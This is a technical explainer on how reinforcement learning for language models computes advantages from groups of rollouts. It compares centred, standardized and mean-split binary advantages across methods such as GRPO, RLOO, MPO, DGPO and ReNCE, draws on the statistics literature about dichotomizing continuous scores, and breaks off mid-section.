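# What is lost when policy optimization binarizes rewards at the group mean

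## Rewards, groups and advantages in language model training

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning late in a large language model's training, once the model can write fluent text, to make it better at solving problems or answering people. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt.

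A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and picks each at random according to its own probabilities, so the same prompt yields different responses on different attempts. Many current methods use this variation by having the model answer one prompt several times, then scoring and comparing all the answers. Each complete response sampled during training is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group of size G. Group sizes vary between papers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the best-known of these methods, describes training with 64 rollouts per question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 16, and *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 8.

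### Where the rewards come from

The reward is the number a rollout receives. There is usually one reward for the whole response, given once the response is complete, and it usually comes from a pass/fail verifier, a graded rubric or a reward model.

A pass/fail verifier returns 1 if a response meets a fixed condition and 0 otherwise. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the common kinds: matching the final answer of a mathematics problem to a known solution, running generated code against tests, and checking that the output follows a required format. The details of the check matter. Singh and colleagues first used a verifier that also accepted answers written outside the required box, and some of their models gradually stopped using the box during training.

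Many tasks have no answer key. A reply to a medical question, for example, can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but careless about a risk. A rubric lets a grader judge these qualities as separate criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. In one version of their method, a second model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric with two essential criteria, one important and one optional has a total weight of 3.0. A response that misses only the optional criterion earns 2.7/3.0, or 0.90, and one that meets only the two essential criteria earns 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. Gunjal and colleagues note that a pass/fail verifier is a rubric with a single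 criterion.

Other rubrics also subtract points for faults. For medical tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives some criteria negative weights but counts only the positive ones in the divisor, so the highest possible reward is 1 and a bad response can score below zero. Designers choose how finely a rubric grades. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes yes/no checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and criteria with several levels as a middle ground.

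A reward model is a trained model that scores responses on a continuous scale. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to train one. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. The training data therefore record which response a person preferred, but not by how much. The reward model learns the size of the gap between two scores from many such comparisons.

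None of these rewards measures exactly what the developer wants. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) treat them all as proxies, even the verifiable ones, because an answer check usually ignores the reasoning that led to the answer and a set of tests never covers everything a program might do.

### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible responses, weighted by their probabilities. Changing the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) changes these probabilities but not the reward for any given response. The gradient of the expected reward (the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest) is therefore the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's reward times the gradient of its probability.

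Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many possible responses. A standard identity gets round the difficulty: the gradient of a probability equals the probability itself times the gradient of its logarithm. With that substitution the sum becomes an average over responses drawn from the model, and a modest number of rollouts is enough to estimate an average. For one prompt the estimate is

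$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where J is the expected reward, θ the parameters, x the prompt, y_i the i-th rollout and π_θ(y_i | x) the probability that the model gives it. A_i is the advantage, the weight on that rollout. In the derivation so far it is simply the reward.

The gradient of a rollout's log-probability is the direction that makes the rollout more likely. A positive advantage moves the model in that direction, a negative one moves it the opposite way, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. The update is the sum of these directions, weighted by their advantages. It does not depend on how the reward was produced, so the reward can be a human rating or a test result as well as a smooth function.

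The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and common methods give every token the same advantage. Singh and colleagues point out that this also penalizes the good steps in a solution that goes wrong only in its last step.

Williams (1992) named this family of algorithms REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams's version already included a baseline term, which is subtracted from the reward.

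### Why subtract a baseline

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the advantage is the raw reward. Every rollout then has a weight of zero or more, so the update pushes up the probability of even poor responses, though less than that of good ones. Over very many samples, the policy still shifts toward better responses, because probabilities must sum to one and the responses with larger pushes gain probability while the others lose it. With a sample of eight, the update is noisy because much of it depends on which responses the model happened to draw, whatever their quality.

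The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from each rollout's reward and use the difference as the rollout's weight. This does not bias the estimate, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own responses (their probabilities sum to one), and so does any constant multiple of it. Williams proved that the estimate stays unbiased for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output, but the same analysis gave no reason to prefer one baseline over another.

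The natural baseline for a response's reward is the model's expected reward on the prompt. Responses that score above it get a positive weight, and those that score below it get a negative one. The expected reward is unknown, so older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network, the critic, to predict it. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the critic is typically about as large as the policy. Estimating the expected reward by the group's average reward takes much less computation.

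Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analysed the error in the gradient estimate when the mean reward of a group of G rollouts replaces the true expected reward as the baseline. The main part of the error is the same with either baseline and shrinks in proportion to 1/G. Estimating the baseline adds a further error that shrinks faster, as 1/G². For large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better, and using no baseline does strictly worse. This optimality result assumes that rewards are bounded and that, for a given prompt, the squared length of a rollout's log-probability gradient is uncorrelated with its reward. The second assumption could fail if, say, longer responses both score higher and have larger gradients, so the group mean is a well-founded baseline but not the best one in every case.

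### Centred and standardized advantages

Subtracting the group mean from each reward gives the centred advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its rewards are spread, gives the standardized advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Both are graded advantages, because both keep the relative sizes of the reward differences within a group.

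Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, uses the standardized form. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it to remove the critic, and also argued that because reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same question, it makes sense to use their scores comparatively. Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor to avoid division by zero. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

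*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing centred advantages by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions on which the rewards vary little. With pass/fail rewards, these are the questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If four rollouts in a group of eight pass, the standard deviation is 0.50 and the division doubles every centred advantage; if only one passes, it is 0.33 and the division triples them. The paper calls this a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant that uses centred advantages without this division. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length, which had softened the penalty on long wrong answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, the drawback of not dividing by the standard deviation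 is that questions with many failures and a few successes lose weight, and those successes may be worth learning from.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models, compares each rollout's reward with the mean of the other G − 1 rewards instead of the mean of all G. This keeps a rollout's own reward out of its baseline, as Williams's condition requires. The difference is slight in practice. Liu and colleagues showed that the RLOO advantage is the centred advantage multiplied by G/(G − 1). This factor is the same for every rollout, so a change in the learning rate (the size of the training step) cancels it.

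These methods may also differ in other parts. GRPO uses clipping to limit how far the probabilities can move in one update, and often adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *OR Else* (2026), which replaces the clipping rule, treats how advantages are computed and the loss that uses them as separate design choices. A change to the advantages can therefore be studied with the rest of the algorithm held fixed.

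### Eight rewards

Suppose a group of eight rollouts has rewards of 0.90, 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.05. One response is excellent, one is bad, and six are middling and close together. The mean is 0.525. The standard deviation is 0.218 if the summed squared deviations are divided by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its GRPO formula. Dividing by seven instead would give 0.233 and shrink all the standardized advantages by the same proportion.

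| Reward | Centred advantage | Standardized advantage | Sign only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.375 | 1.72 | +1 |
| 0.62 | 0.095 | 0.44 | +1 |
| 0.58 | 0.055 | 0.25 | +1 |
| 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.11 | +1 |
| 0.52 | −0.005 | −0.02 | −1 |
| 0.50 | −0.025 | −0.11 | −1 |
| 0.48 | −0.045 | −0.21 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −0.475 | −2.18 | −1 |

Subtracting the baseline from the raw rewards reduces the average squared weight in this group from 0.323 to 0.048. If gradient length is unrelated to reward, as Zhou and colleagues assume, the mean square of a rollout's contribution to the update also falls almost sevenfold. RLOO multiplies each centred advantage by 8/7. For the best rollout, the other seven rewards average 0.471, so its RLOO advantage is 0.429, compared with a centred advantage of 0.375.

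In both graded columns, the excellent rollout and the bad one dominate the update. The rollout that scored 0.52 hardly affects it, which seems right because its score is so close to the average.

The last column records only whether each reward is above or below the mean, as some training methods do. This gives 0.55 the same label as 0.90, which is 0.35 higher, and the opposite label from 0.52, which is only 0.03 lower. Training then pushes the model away from the 0.52 response as strongly as from the 0.05 one.

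Zhou and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate with a group-mean baseline is, up to a constant factor, an average over all pairs of rollouts, with each pair weighted in proportion to the difference between its two rewards. With graded rewards, the pair 0.90 and 0.55 gets almost twelve times the weight of the pair 0.55 and 0.52. Replacing the rewards with binary labels, split at a group mean between 0.52 and 0.55, gives the first pair zero weight and the second pair the same weight as the pair 0.90 and 0.05.

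Binarizing pass/fail rewards at the group mean loses almost nothing, since each group contains only two values. Rubrics and reward models produce finer differences between responses. These may carry real information about quality, in which case binary labels discard signal and turn a trivial gap into a large one. They may also be partly scoring error, and then ignoring them could help. The question is which effect prevails, and under what conditions.

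## What it means to split a group at its mean reward

A mean split gives each rollout a label that depends only on which side of the group mean its reward falls:

$$b_i = \mathrm{sign}(r_i - \bar r)$$

A reward above the group mean gets the label +1, and one below it gets −1. Training can use these labels directly as advantages or pass them to a loss that contrasts the two sets. Unlike centring, the split discards each reward's distance from the mean.

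Splitting a group at its mean reward pushes each rollout in the same direction as a centred advantage would, because that direction depends only on the advantage's sign, as *GDEPO* (2026) shows for GRPO-style training. But the split changes how strongly rollouts are pushed, so the overall update can still point in a different direction.

A method can use the sign of the advantage without binarizing it. Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), from *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), removes every rollout with a zero or negative advantage and leaves the other advantages unchanged. In the group of eight, the rollouts that scored 0.90 and 0.55 would keep their standardized advantages of 1.72 and 0.11, and WAPO would remove the bottom four.

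### Other ways to divide or order a group

The table applies the mean split and four related schemes to the same eight rewards. The fixed threshold counts a reward of 0.60 or more as a pass. The ranked scheme assigns the eight ranks evenly spaced advantages between +1 and −1.

| Reward | Mean split | Fixed threshold | Median split | Best versus rest | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1.00 |
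| 0.62 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +0.71 |
| 0.58 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +0.43 |
| 0.55 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +0.14 |
| 0.52 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.14 |
| 0.50 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.43 |
| 0.48 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.71 |
| 0.05 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |

A fixed threshold turns a graded reward into a pass/fail reward, so a rollout's label depends only on its own score. If the model improves and all eight rewards rise by 0.10, six rollouts reach the threshold instead of two. The mean split gives the same labels as before, because the mean has also risen by 0.10. A fixed threshold can also leave a whole group on one side, in which case the group contributes nothing to the update after centring. A mean split puts rollouts on both sides in every group unless all the rewards are equal.

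A median split puts half the group on each side. The median here is 0.535, close enough to the mean of 0.525 to give the same labels. If the worst rollout had scored 0.30 instead of 0.05, the mean would be 0.556 and the 0.55 rollout would fall below it, while the median would not change. *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that also sorts the responses and cuts the list at a chosen position, but it sorts by a property other than reward and then compares the average rewards of the two parts.

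Best-versus-rest labels only the top rollout positive, or several if they tie for the top, so in this group the 0.62 rollout becomes a negative example. Ranking keeps the whole order but makes every step the same size, so the gap of 0.03 between 0.55 and 0.52 counts as much as the gap of 0.43 between 0.48 and 0.05.

Unlike the mean split, the median split, best-versus-rest and ranking depend only on the order of the rewards. Squaring the eight rewards preserves their order, so those three columns stay the same. But the mean of the squared rewards is 0.323, so the rollout with reward 0.55, which becomes 0.303 when squared, moves to the negative side of the mean split. The mean split uses the sizes of the rewards to set its threshold and then discards them.

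### MPO and its weighted form

Several published methods sort responses into a better and a worse set and then train the model to favour the better set. Their starting point is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses in which one is preferred to the other. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the trained model makes it than a frozen reference model does:

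$$s(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, extend this from two responses to two sets. The MPO loss for one prompt is

$$L = -\log \frac{\sum_{y \in Y^+} e^{\beta s(y)}}{\sum_{y \in Y^+ \cup Y^-} e^{\beta s(y)}}$$

where Y⁺ is the better set, Y⁻ the worse set and β a scaling constant. The fraction is the probability of picking a member of the better set if each response's chance of selection is proportional to its exponentiated score. With one response in each set, the formula reduces to DPO.

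The gradient of the loss determines how strongly each response is pushed up or down. A response in the worse set is pushed down in proportion to its share of the denominator. A response in the better set is pushed up in proportion to its share of the numerator minus its share of the denominator. At the first training step the model equals its reference, so every score is zero and all the shares within a set are equal. If the group of eight is split at its mean, each of the four better responses gets 1/4 − 1/8 = +1/8, and each of the four worse ones gets −1/8. These are the mean-split labels divided by eight. The shares change as the model moves away from its reference, but the formula for them never includes the rewards.

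Basic MPO accepts any two sets of responses. In the experiments where the model being trained generated the responses, Gupta and colleagues sampled five per prompt, used the two best as Y⁺ and the two worst as Y⁻, and dropped the middle one. This selection depends only on how the five responses rank. They also tested a best-versus-rest baseline, MPO-1vsk.

The weighted form, W-MPO, does split at the mean. Responses that score above the prompt's mean reward form the better set and all others form the worse set. W-MPO then adds a term to each response's exponent that grows with its distance from the mean:

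$$\beta s(y) + \alpha \, |r(y) - \bar r|$$

A response far from the mean has a larger exponent and therefore a larger share, so training moves it more than other responses in the same set. Gupta and colleagues added this term because the basic loss ignores differences in quality within a set, and because they regard outliers as the most informative examples. The weights thus restore information about distance from the mean that the split removed.

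Gupta and colleagues, however, give two versions of the term, with opposite effects on bad responses. The main text and the printed code use the absolute distance, as above. An appendix and its pseudocode use the signed deviation, which is negative for every response below the mean. In the worse set, a negative term shrinks a response's share of the denominator and so weakens the push against it. At the first step, with α at 5 and the group of eight, the signed version pushes the 0.05 response down about a tenth as hard as the 0.52 response, while the absolute version pushes it down about ten times harder, as intended.

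The strength of the weighting is also uncertain. The paper recommends an α of 10 and a β between 0.01 and 0.05 for scores from 0 to 10. The formula multiplies the rewards by α, but the printed code divides them by α and then multiplies the distance from the mean by β. With the printed code, a response three points from the mean would get at most 1.5% more weight than one at the mean. If the experiments used this code at these settings, W-MPO was very close to an unweighted mean split.

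Much the same team later published a plain mean split, REFA-Dynamic, in *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024). It uses the same two sets and a similar loss, with an extra constant that scales the penalty on the worse set. It has no reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. The loss can therefore push two responses on the same side of the mean by different amounts from the start of training, but this difference comes from the model's own probabilities, not the rewards. A weighted variant, W-REFA, adds back the signed deviation from the mean reward. The team used W-REFA on existing datasets with reliable scores and preferred the unweighted loss for freshly sampled responses, where they worried more about noise in the reward model.

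### DGPO

*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DGPO, a method for training image diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many steps. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images and a reward model assigns each one a reward. DGPO computes GRPO's standardized advantages from these rewards, puts images with a positive advantage in the better set and all others in the worse set, and weights each image by the absolute value of its advantage. The loss falls as the better set's weighted total score increases relative to the worse set's. As in DPO, an image's score reflects how much more likely the trained model makes it than the reference model does. DGPO estimates this from how well each model removes noise from the image.

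The weights serve to cancel a constant in each image's implied reward. This constant depends on the prompt and can't be computed in practice, but it cancels if the weights in the two sets have the same total. Standardized advantages sum to zero, so using their absolute values as weights meets this condition. In the group of eight, the weights in each set add up to 2.52. If every image had a weight of 1, the constant would cancel only when the two sets were the same size.

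DGPO adds the better set's weighted scores and subtracts the worse set's. Multiplying the absolute value of an advantage by its sign gives back the original advantage, so the quantity inside the loss is simply

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, s(y_i)$$

with the ordinary standardized advantages. The gradient for a prompt weights the images by those advantages, times one factor common to the whole group. Although DGPO describes its data as two sets, it loses none of the reward information that GRPO uses.

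### ReNCE

Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, apply a best-versus-rest division to mathematical reasoning. The name refers to noise contrastive estimation, a technique that trains a model to pick a correct item out of a set of wrong ones. Each iteration has the following steps:

1. The current model samples eight rollouts per prompt, and a checker scores them.
2. Every rollout with the group's highest reward becomes a positive, and all the others become negatives.
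3. The algorithm keeps a prompt for the current update only if at most half of its rollouts are positives and at least one is a negative. It permanently removes a prompt once more than 80% of its rollouts are positives.
4. Each positive competes separately against all the negatives in a softmax, and the loss averages over the positives. A penalty discourages large moves away from the model that produced the rollouts.

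The score inside the softmax has two parts:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha \,(r_{\max} - r(y))$$

The first part compares the trained model with the model that produced the rollouts. The second part is a margin equal to the reward gap between this rollout and the best one. The margin is zero for a positive rollout and largest for the worst negative, so training pushes the worst negative down hardest. Zhang and Stratos added the margin because the first part does not depend on rewards.

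The margin restores reward differences only among the negatives, and only weakly at ReNCE's setting of α = 0.5. If ReNCE trained on the group of eight, it would push the 0.05 rollout down only a third harder than the 0.62 rollout at the first step. The effect is even smaller with the rewards ReNCE actually uses: 1 for a correct answer in the required box, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the box and 0 for anything else. When a group contains a correct rollout, the margin makes the initial push against an unboxed answer about 5% stronger than against a boxed wrong one.

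With these rewards and groups of eight, the mean split would give the same labels as ReNCE's rule. A single correct rollout raises the group mean to at least 0.125, above the 0.1 reward for a boxed wrong answer. If no rollout is correct, the mean of a mixed group lies between 0 and 0.1, and both rules make the boxed wrong answers positives.

The next table shows how each method would weight the eight rewards at the first training step. MPO's sets come from splitting the group at its mean reward, and W-MPO uses α = 5. The columns use different scales, so weights are comparable only within a column.

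| Reward | MPO | W-MPO, absolute | W-MPO, signed | DGPO | ReNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.125 | +0.353 | +0.127 | +1.72 | +0.897 |
| 0.62 | +0.125 | +0.087 | +0.031 | +0.44 | −0.118 |
| 0.58 | +0.125 | +0.071 | +0.026 | +0.25 | −0.121 |
| 0.55 | +0.125 | +0.061 | +0.022 | +0.11 | −0.123 |
| 0.52 | −0.125 | −0.041 | −0.073 | −0.02 | −0.125 |
| 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.046 | −0.066 | −0.11 | −0.126 |
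| 0.48 | −0.125 | −0.051 | −0.060 | −0.21 | −0.127 |
| 0.05 | −0.125 | −0.435 | −0.007 | −2.18 | −0.158 |

Only the MPO column is fully binary, but even the absolute version of W-MPO still shows some effect of the split. Its weights jump from +0.061 to −0.041 between two rewards that differ by 0.03, whereas DGPO's weights pass smoothly through zero.

### Rewards exactly at the mean

A rollout's reward often equals the group mean when the rubric is coarse, but rarely does when rewards are finely graded. If four rollouts score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, for example, two of them score exactly the mean of 0.5. A sign function labels these two zero, so they have no effect on the update. *HPO* (2026) likewise treats rollouts with zero advantage as neutral. W-MPO, REFA-Dynamic and DGPO put them in the worse set, which leaves one positive and three negatives. A rule that counted the mean as a success would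 give three positives and one negative.

The effect of the tie rule, which decides the side for a response whose reward equals the mean, depends on how the method weights responses. DGPO weights each response by the size of its advantage, which is zero at the mean, so its tie rule doesn't affect training. In W-MPO, a response at the mean adds no distance but still contributes to the denominator, and training lowers its probability.

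W-MPO may skip a prompt whose better set is empty, because the loss would be the logarithm of zero. The better set is empty only when all the responses earn the same reward, since otherwise at least one lies above the mean. Centred advantages and a sign function need no special rule because they give zero for every response in such a group.

Rounding error can break this last guarantee for the sign function. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 three times and dividing by three gives a number slightly above 0.1. Three rollouts that each scored 0.1 would all fall below their computed mean, and the sign function would give all three −1, so a mean split needs a tolerance around zero. The same error is harmless in a centred advantage, where it stays around 10⁻¹⁷, and the small constant in GRPO's divisor keeps it small after standardization.

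### When the split loses nothing

Pass/fail rewards can be reconstructed from the labels that the split produces. In a group with both passes and failures, the mean lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every pass is above it and every failure is below it. *HPO* states formally that a rollout has a positive advantage exactly when it succeeds and at least one other rollout in its group fails.

With pass/fail rewards, the labels +1 and −1 are enough to recover the standardized advantages. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) notes that the success rate fully determines the standard deviation of these rewards. If three of eight rollouts pass, standardizing either the rewards or the labels gives 1.29 for a pass and −0.77 for a failure. Using the labels directly as advantages keeps the information but changes the relative weight of passes and failures, unless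 exactly half the group passes.

The same holds for any group with only two distinct rewards. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) points out that standardized advantages stay the same if a constant is added to every reward or every reward is multiplied by a positive constant. A group in which every response earns the same format bonus on top of a pass/fail score therefore behaves like a pass/fail group. A group with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 does too, although its gap is a tenth as wide. Centred advantages would preserve that difference in gap size, which a mean split would remove.

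A group of two is the extreme case. If the rewards are a and b, with a the larger, each is (a − b)/2 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also (a − b)/2. The standardized advantages are therefore always +1 and −1, the same as the mean-split labels. A pair with rewards of 0.90 and 0.05 gets the same advantages as a pair with 0.55 and 0.52. Standardization has already removed the size of the gap, so splitting at the mean loses no further information.

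Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, studied GRPO with two rollouts per prompt and got results close to those with sixteen in their mathematics experiments. They showed that GRPO with pass/fail rewards is already contrastive, because its objective is, up to a factor that depends on the prompt, an average over the passing rollouts minus an average over the failing ones. They also calculated the average advantage over many pairs. If p is the model's chance of passing, a passing rollout gets +1 when its partner fails, with probability 1 − p, and 0 when its partner passes too. Its average advantage is therefore 1 − p, and for a failing rollout the average is −p. These are the centred advantages one would compute from the true success rate, which cannot be determined from a single pair.

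The same reasoning gives a different answer for continuous rewards, which Wu and colleagues leave to future work. A rollout gets +1 when it beats its partner and −1 when it loses, so its average advantage is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. If the 0.62 rollout were paired at random with one of the other seven in its group, it would win six times in seven and lose once, for an average advantage of 0.71. Doing this for all eight rewards reproduces the ranked column of the first table. Over many pairs, training on continuous rewards two at a time recovers the order of the rewards but not their sizes.

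Compared with standardized advantages, a mean split can lose reward information only in a group with at least three distinct rewards. For example, rewards of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.05 have standardized advantages of 1.15, 0.14 and −1.29, but a split at their mean of 0.50 gives the first two the same label.

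## What statisticians say about splitting continuous scores in two

For decades, statisticians have studied two-way splits, which they call dichotomization, mostly in research on people. A psychologist might measure anxiety on a 40-point scale and then compare "high" scorers with "low" scorers instead of using the scores themselves. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) found dichotomization in 110 of 958 articles that three psychology journals published between 1998 and 2000. Only about a fifth of the 110 gave a reason for it.

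Statisticians mostly criticize splitting continuous scores in research studies, which test hypotheses about how one quantity relates to another. Training doesn't involve testing hypotheses, so an objection from this literature applies to splitting rewards at the group mean only if the same harm can occur in training.

### What a split does to a correlation

A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that if two quantities are jointly normal, replacing one with a high/low label split at its mean shrinks their correlation to 0.798 of its original size. A correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.32, and the share of variation accounted for falls from 16% to 10%.

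Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, give a short proof. Rescale the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then label each one +1 or −1 according to its sign. The labels also have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between scores and labels is the average of their product. A score times its own sign is its absolute value, and for a normal distribution the average absolute value is

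$$E|X| = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$$

If another quantity is a linear function of the scores plus independent noise, its correlation with the labels equals its correlation with the scores multiplied by the same factor.

Cohen also gives the factor for a cut at any other point:

$$\frac{h}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Here h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut and p is the proportion of cases on one side of it. The factor is largest when the cut is at the mean.

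| Distance of cut from mean (standard deviations) | Cases in the smaller set | Factor for the correlation | Share of explained variation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.798 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.762 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 0.662 | 44% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.519 | 27% |

Splitting the scores weakens the evidence for a correlation about as much as discarding 36% of the cases. The strength of that evidence grows with the size of the correlation and with the square root of the number of cases, so multiplying the correlation by 0.798 has about the same effect as multiplying the number of cases by 0.798², or 0.637.

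Cohen showed the same thing using statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 people, a standard test has a power of 0.78. Splitting one variable at its mean lowers the power to 0.57, which the original scores would reach with 50 people. Cohen put the typical loss at about 38% of cases, slightly more than the 36% that the formula gives. To reach a power of 0.80, a researcher who splits the scores needs 133 people instead of 84.

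The losses also appear in real data. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006) argued against splitting predictors in medical research. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a note by two of them, gives an example from a study of liver disease. A model that used patients' full bilirubin measurements explained 31% more of the variability than one that split bilirubin at its median.

Cohen's result matters in training because the policy gradient is closely related to a correlation. A rollout's log-probability gradient averages to zero, so the average of reward times gradient is the covariance of the two. Dividing that covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation. A mean split replaces the rewards with labels and leaves the gradients unchanged, just as Cohen split one variable and left the other. If rewards and gradients were jointly normal, a mean split would have an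 efficiency of about 64%.

That figure holds only if the average gradient changes linearly with the reward and the rewards are roughly normal. Cohen thought that only extreme departures from normality would matter much, and that in real data the factors might be 1% to 15% higher. Rewards within a small group can be further from normal, which can raise or lower the factor. When a split at the mean puts half the scores on each side, the factor equals their average distance from the mean divided by their standard deviation. It is 1 for pass/fail rewards when half the group passes and 0.87 for rewards spread evenly over a range. For the group of eight it is only 0.63, because two extreme rewards account for most of the spread.

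### Reliability, curves and lucky samples

Researchers sometimes split a score in two because they distrust its fine distinctions. They argue that even a crude anxiety scale can separate anxious people from calm ones, so the two-group label should be more reliable than the original score. MacCallum and colleagues tested this argument under the standard model of measurement, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from the true scores.

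In a simulation of 10,000 people at each of several levels of reliability, splitting the observed scores at the median lowered a reliability of 0.80 to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on the definition of the true score that the label should reflect. The label ignores real differences between people on the same side of the cut, and a small error can reverse the label of someone close to the cut.

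Reward models make errors too, and splitting their scores during training involves the same trade-off. The mean split ignores errors that leave a rollout on the correct side of the mean, but it magnifies small errors that move a rollout across it. MacCallum and colleagues' result carries over if the errors are about equally large at every level of reward. It applies less well to a reward model that is usually accurate but occasionally gives a bad response an extremely high score.

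Splitting on a noisy score can also mislead researchers who measure the same people twice. *Seven Pervasive Statistical Flaws in Cognitive Training Interventions* (Moreau, Kirk and Waldie, 2016) describes studies that select low scorers on a first test and then look for improvement on a second. Some of those people scored low through bad luck, so their average rises even if the intervention does nothing. This problem has no direct counterpart in a mean split, because the algorithm doesn't score a rollout again to see whether it has improved, but it could affect a developer who labels some prompts "hard" after one noisy round of scoring and then reports progress on them.

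A split can also hide the shape of a relationship. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* (Morera, Dane'el and colleagues, 2023) examines health literacy and the ability to read nutrition labels in 612 people. The correlation was 0.30, but it fell to 0.14 when the researchers split health literacy scores into high (7 or more out of 9) and low. With 69% of people below the cut, Cohen's formula predicts a fall only to about 0.23. The additional loss probably occurs because the relationship is curved. In the fitted model, accuracy in reading labels rose with health literacy up to a score of about 6, levelled off and then declined slightly. Most of the useful differences were therefore among people grouped together as "low".

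The equivalent in training would be a task where most of the informative differences lie on one side of the group mean. For example, some failed proofs may have a correct first half while others contain nothing useful. A rubric with partial credit separates them, but a split at the mean may put them all in the worse set. This matters only if the reward differences within a set reflect something the model should learn, rather than, say, the grader's formatting preferences.

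A split always lowers the correlation in a normal population, but it can raise the correlation in a particular sample by chance. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.30, and in 2,430 of them the correlation was higher after a median split. With a population correlation of 0.10, this happened in 4,126 samples. Increases became rarer as samples grew, and with 300 cases and a population correlation of 0.50, there were only 2. A researcher who tries both analyses and finds a stronger result after splitting has therefore learned little about which one is better. Similarly, a training experiment in which a binary method beats a graded one by a small margin in a single run is weak evidence that the binary method is better.

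### Spurious effects from splitting two predictors

The losses so far make real effects harder to see. Splitting can also create the appearance of an effect where none exists. Suppose that exam marks depend only on hours of study, and that students who study more also drink more coffee. Adjusting for the exact hours would show that coffee makes no difference. But if the data record only whether each student studied more or less than average, coffee can appear to improve marks, because within the "more" group, the heavier coffee drinkers tend to have studied longer.

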